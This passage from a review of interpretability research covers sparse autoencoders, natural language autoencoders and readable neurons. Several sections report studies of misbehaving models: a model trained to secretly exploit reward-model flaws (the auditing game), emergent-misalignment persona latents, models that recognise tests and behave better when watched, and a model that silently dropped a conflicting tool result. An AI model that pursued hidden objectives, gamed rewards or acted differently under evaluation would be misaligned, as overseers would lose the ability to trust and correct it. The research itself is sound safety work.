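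The reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information, and a test on familiar data alone would have missed most of the loss. A linear probe trained on Gemma Scope reconstructions scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activations on familiar test data, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data.

Smith and colleagues were unsure what to conclude about dictionaries in general. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to express it. Or the dictionary might have learned simple concepts badly. Even an ideal dictionary could contain accurate latents for misleading patterns, which a classifier could pick just as easily.

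The test was also slightly unfair to the dictionary, because the team had used it to clean the data for the linear probes. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, and wrote that they might never have noticed with linear probes alone.

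The team announced that it would lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. It reasoned that if dictionaries were going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. The team said its own result was not enough to justify the change, but other groups had found similar failures in probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge. Most of the successes backed by a clear comparison came from narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing one kind of code. The team concluded that dictionaries were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them.

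It also said it was not abandoning the method, which it still thought useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. Nine months later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2.

### Whether better reconstruction helps

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, checked whether lower reconstruction error at a given L0, the usual aim of new autoencoder designs, brings better results on other tasks. They trained over 200 dictionaries with seven designs, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and with L0 between 20 and 1,000, and scored them on eight measures. Two of these were new:

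- For spurious correlation removal, they train a classifier on biased data, for example to recognise professions when all the doctors are men. They then switch off the latents most linked to gender and measure how much the classifier's accuracy on profession improves.
- For targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the latents most linked to one class, such as one profession, and check that this harms the classifier for that class but not for the others.

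Reconstruction error often ranked the designs differently from the other measures. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK reconstructed activations best, and Matryoshka dictionaries were among the weaker designs at reconstruction. Yet Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0. The original ReLU design was worst at reconstruction but, at an L0 above 200, best at detecting a concept with one latent.

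Adding latents raised automated interpretability scores but made most designs worse for removing spurious correlations. No single L0 suited every task, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

These comparisons depend on how reliable the measures are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a follow-up by one of SAEBench's authors, scored one fixed dictionary five times with different random seeds. With 50 latents switched off, its average score for targeted probe perturbation was 0.094, but two dictionaries' scores would have to differ by at least 0.083 for a single comparison to be meaningful. Scores on both new measures also sometimes fell as training went on, which, taken literally, would mean an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one.

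Chanin recommends dropping both measures. They were two of the five on which Matryoshka dictionaries had done best, so the evidence for that design now comes more from absorption, probing and the editing of single facts. When he compared four closely related Matryoshka designs, a different design came first on many of the measures for each of three training seeds. The most reliable measure he tested was a form of probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, but even it could not reliably separate such similar designs.

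SAEBench's main conclusion doesn't depend on the two faulty measures. It also fits the results of Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data, where explained variance poorly indicated how many features a dictionary had recovered. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing.

### Known and unknown concepts

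All these tasks start from a concept that the researcher has already chosen. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), co-written by three of the researchers behind the atomic theory, had already argued in June 2025 that a dictionary is the wrong tool for such tasks. It distinguishes acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. Here "unknown" means that the researcher can't say in advance which concept will answer the question, even if that concept is familiar.

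Their explanation for the failures is that a reconstruction contains no more information than the activation it came from, so a probe with enough labelled data has little to gain from it. For steering, the alternative is to prompt a model that companies have trained to follow prompts. But neither a probe nor a prompt can list concepts for someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

Faulty latents also do less harm in discovery than in monitoring. For example, a latent might lead a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, even though it misses a third of such headlines. The researcher can then have people or a language model mark every headline about protests, and test the idea without using the latent again. A monitoring system that relied on the latent would miss those cases.

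The best evidence that dictionaries help find unknown concepts comes from a 2025 study by Movva and colleagues. They trained dictionaries on text embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome, such as how many people clicked on a headline, and used a language model's label for each latent as a hypothesis. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than selecting coordinates of the embeddings directly, prompting a language model, or using topic models or counts of short phrases. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful. The study is weaker evidence that dictionaries reveal how a model works, because it looks for patterns in text and uses the language model only to read the text.

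Lindsey and colleagues studied how a Claude model completes a rhyme whose first line ends in "grab it". They used a network closely related to the sparse autoencoder, but which predicts a later layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input. They found that units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggests that it plans its rhymes. They confirmed this by intervening on the units.

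The distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't explain every negative result. Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for problems in datasets that they didn't already know about. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent that responded to full stops separated the two quite well, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in one. In a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent's activations didn't match many of the labels. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences classed 25% of the labels as wrong.

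An ordinary logistic regression led to the same conclusions as both of these apparent discoveries. The researchers found the full stops by running the regression on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active. They did this after they had learned from the latents what to expect, so it is hard to say whether they would have found the full stops with the regression alone. They also note that a dictionary can point to several separate patterns at once, while a single probe gives one broad direction.

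Peng, Movva and colleagues have softened their position a little. The 2026 version of their paper drops "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the end of the title and cites improving results on known concepts, including Arad and colleagues' work on steering.

### A hidden objective

Auditing a model for hidden goals is a natural test of the argument, since the auditors can't know what to look for. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turned this problem into a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model first learned about these supposed flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, from invented documents. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this.

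Three teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team could only talk to the model, without access to its internals or training data, and did not find it.

The dictionary let auditors see which latents were active when the model behaved oddly. Some of these pointed to text about reward models, which gave the auditors a lead before they had guessed the topic. But the teams that succeeded also had the training data, where the invented documents described the flaws openly. Someone who searched the data for reward models would have found them without the dictionary. The dictionary could matter more for a real hidden objective, which might leave no such documents, but the game didn't test this. Smith and colleagues nevertheless cite the game as an example of the exploratory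 work for which they still consider dictionaries promising.

### Persona latents behind emergent misalignment

Researchers discovered by accident that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for latents that became more active after such training.

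*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports several latents for "misaligned personas". The one for a toxic persona had the strongest influence. Turning it up made a normal model misaligned, and turning it down made a misaligned model behave better. Its activity also distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, sometimes before the team's usual tests of the models' answers found a problem.

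In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) similarly found that harmful fine-tuning of four open-weight models strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single latents made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The team then searched a million web documents for text linked to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

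A simpler method can find a direction that does much of this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Soligo and colleagues that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in their activations. Researchers can estimate such a direction by subtracting the average activation on normal answers from the average on misaligned ones. This requires a model that is already misaligned, but no dictionary.

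The dictionary provides a description of the change, which the subtraction doesn't. It split the change into labelled parts, and the labels suggested that the model was adopting a character from its training text. This gave researchers an idea to test, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested it with a different method. The paper argues that a direction taken from a misaligned model may only describe the result of the fine-tuning, so it extracts the persona directions before any fine-tuning and compares them with random directions.

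### Latents in system cards

AI companies have also used dictionaries when testing new models before release. In its September 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic investigated whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. The company used transcripts of its alignment tests to compare how strongly latents activated at different stages of training. Some of the latents whose activation had increased most responded to fake or suspicious content. When Anthropic suppressed such latents, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

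The model sometimes said outright that it thought it was being tested, so the suspicion that it recognized tests did not come from the dictionary. Anthropic also made steering directions without a dictionary, using pairs of prompts that differed in whether they looked like a test. The dictionary's latents provided evidence that this recognition had grown during training, and Anthropic could use them to reduce it without first writing the pairs. Anthropic has since added natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences, to its audit tools.

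## 2026: readable neurons and plain-language descriptions as alternatives

After a sparse autoencoder is trained, a language model generates a tentative label for each latent from the inputs that activate it. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need this step because its code is a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. That autumn, other researchers argued that training an extra network is unnecessary because a model's own neurons are readable.

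### From an activation to text and back

The method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one residual-stream activation in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads the description and outputs a vector. Training tries to minimize

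‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. If ĥ also has length 1, this equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the negative of this as the reward, so a perfect reconstruction gets 0 and a vector at right angles to the activation gets −2.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is harder to train because it samples its words from its predicted probabilities, and gradients cannot pass back through the sampling step, so the researchers use reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with above-average reward more likely. If three descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the third, which has the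 lowest error, becomes more likely and the first less likely.

The objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a piece of text. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. Training on the summaries alone brought the explained variance to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

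### How a text differs from a sparse code

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation as a sum, so researchers can calculate what each latent adds and which direction in the activation switched it on. With a plain-language description, the effect of deleting one sentence on the reconstruction depends on the other sentences, and researchers can't trace a claim back to a particular part of the activation.

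A plain-language description can express relations between concepts in one sentence, such as "The user writes in English but is probably a native Russian speaker." With a dictionary, either one latent must represent exactly that idea or the reader must combine separate latents for Russian, English and the user. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the method as replacing the learned dictionary with "ordinary English". The verbalizer might also detect information that a sparse autoencoder can miss because the model doesn't store it along straight directions. But a network that powerful could make its own inferences and describe things that the activation doesn't contain, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the most worrying possibility.

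The text is also long enough to contain a hidden code. Listing which 100 latents are active in a dictionary of 131,072 takes about 1,200 bits, plus the bits needed for their strengths. A 500-token text from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 8,300 bits. The team checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

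### What the descriptions found

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The plain-language descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, in one case even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue for Russian. The team therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which only the prompt had been translated.

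In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The team confirmed this by tracing the effects of sparse autoencoder latents, including one for numbers ending in 91.

The researchers also edited descriptions to test them. For the rhyme about the rabbit, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the resulting vectors. The model stopped writing "rabbit", but the edit produced the intended rhyme only about half the time.

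A harder test used the model with a hidden objective from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. The human teams that succeeded in that game could read the training data. In the new test, an AI agent did the auditing, and the researchers trained both a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that contained none of the invented documents. With the natural language autoencoder's descriptions, agents could identify the root cause without access to the training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any version of the test. It had latents for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

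The verbalizer had an advantage over the sparse autoencoder because it began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held what that model had learned from the documents. The advantage is fair, since an auditor of a real model could start from a copy too. The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

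Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Nobody can check what the model believed, but the rate moved in the expected direction when the team made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards thinking it was in a test.

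### Descriptions that are wrong

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred on neighbouring tokens, so the team reads the descriptions for recurring themes. These checks cover only claims about the text, not the claims about the model's reasoning that auditors care about most.

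The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a related problem in Qwen3-8B. All their test scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to name a suitable method for a maths problem or to reveal when a book was written. A description can earn a good reward by repeating the text, so training may remove facts that help an auditor but do little for the reconstruction.

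Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short final training phase in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also found good evidence that descriptions can reveal information missing from a model's answers. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying the native language of an essay's writer when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the essay.

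The dependence on the starting summaries remains a concern. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares systems that started from plausible descriptions with ones that started from implausible descriptions, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. Reinforcement learning lowered plausibility from 21% to 7.6% in the first group and raised it only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the second. If larger models behave the same way, much of the descriptions' plausibility comes from the starting summaries rather than from optimizing reconstruction. Anthropic's test scores did improve with training on its own models, so model size may matter.

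Compute also limits the method. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating about 5 million tokens, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs two matrix multiplications per token.

### The return to neurons

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 study of the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, that most neurons in modern models are readable as they are.

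In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the stream x:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here g and u are the neuron's two input directions, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. Because u·x can be negative, a neuron can be strongly active with either sign. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and counts them separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 ratings scored zero.

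Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines, which could be one job or several. Some of its apparently unrelated activity came just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool did not detect because it used only the preceding text.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks to zero on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

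Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases that work alike into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For instance, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible replacement could. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens.

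The 95% figure has the same weakness as detection scores for latents. If a neuron is strongly active in 1% of passages and the judge misclassifies 5% of both active and inactive passages, only about 16% of the passages it labels as active will actually be active. The simulation result is harder to achieve with a vague description, so it is better evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

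In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what neurons output rather than what activates them. A neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector w to the residual stream, whatever activates it. The researchers read these vectors with a tool called the J-lens. According to Elie's *J-space, open models*, the J-lens is computed by slightly changing the stream at one layer, measuring how the final layer changes, and averaging over many texts. The resulting matrix turns w into a list of the tokens that w makes more or less likely.

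One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by the texts that activate it, and a label written from those texts doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

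This measure is narrower than the usual definition of polysemanticity. A neuron would pass even if it added one concept when its activation was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative. A lens that translates effects into tokens may also miss effects that no token expresses.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and latents performed similarly. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. The main advantage of neurons may be that researchers can use them without training a dictionary.

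### How many neurons does one token need?

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model, and it leaves out a shared MLP block that processes every token. The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule when that block is included. Ranking all the neurons together instead lowers the share to 12% for the same 2.9% rise in loss.

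The same post tests 23 models against that limit. In the families without experts, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

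Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a full account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would have 286,000 entries. Researchers would still need some way to summarize the entries, even if each neuron is readable as claimed. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another objection, that the Goodfire results depend on the texts the team sampled. Safety researchers care most about unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks, nonsense, or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and a neuron that does one thing in ordinary text might do something else on those inputs.

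### Why neurons mix concepts

The older explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features together. Cammarata offers evidence against this from InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have remained. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than arbitrary mixtures.

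He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one pattern and then extends to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains the original letter sequence. The combination might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

Neurons can also mix concepts without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron and four equally common features, in which the loss falls from 0.82 to 0.69 when the neuron responds to two features instead of one. They also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still mixed concepts. They attributed this to the loss that language models use for predicting the next token, and noted that a squared-error loss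 need not have this effect.

In that example, the loss is the same whichever two features a neuron combines, but a small change brings it closer to Cammarata's picture. Suppose features A and B are followed by the same next token, while C and D are each followed by a different one. If a neuron responds to A and B, the next token is certain when the neuron is active and one of two equally likely tokens when it isn't, so the average loss is ½ ln 2, or 0.35. If it responds to A and C, the loss is still 0.69. Training to reduce the loss can therefore mix concepts while favouring related ones, and a neuron for "John" is the sort of result one would expect.

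Some researchers at Anthropic still hold the older view. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context. The dispute is partly about terminology, since Goodfire's modes are also roles that depend on context. But the InceptionV1 result is hard to dismiss as a difference in definitions. It has no counterpart in language models, where nobody has yet shown that a change of architecture alone makes a model's unreadable neurons readable.

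### The stream has no neurons

Making neurons readable would not make the residual stream readable. The MLP blocks contribute a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … to the stream, with one term for every neuron in the layers so far, where a is the neuron's activation and w is its output vector. Researchers can record each term while the model runs, but later layers receive only the total. A total of (1, 1) might come from one neuron that added (1, 1), or from two that added (1, 0) and (0, 1). The stream also contains attention outputs, which come from the streams of earlier tokens rather than from neurons, and those streams are mixtures themselves.

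By the last layer of the largest Gemma 3 model, about 286,000 neurons have contributed meaningfully to a stream of about 5,400 dimensions. If they all wrote with equal strength in random directions, a later neuron reading one of them would receive noise about √(286,000/5,400) ≈ 7 times as large as the signal. The real directions therefore can't be random. Many neurons must write in related directions, and later layers may respond to the sum of their contributions. This would fit Templeton and colleagues' finding that most latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's stream did not closely follow any single neuron.

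Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream has far more to carry for its size, and that superposition in both places would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and the original reason for training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream would still hold. Turner and colleagues add that even perfectly readable units would have misleading connections, because everything they exchange passes through the same few dimensions. Two units that are never active together can still have a large weight between them.

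A direction in the stream may also not have a fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that steer towards one task each, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. He had to search for these vectors, so they may be rare in ordinary text. But they show that someone can label every vector in a sum, whether it comes from a neuron or a latent, and still not know what the model will do with the total.
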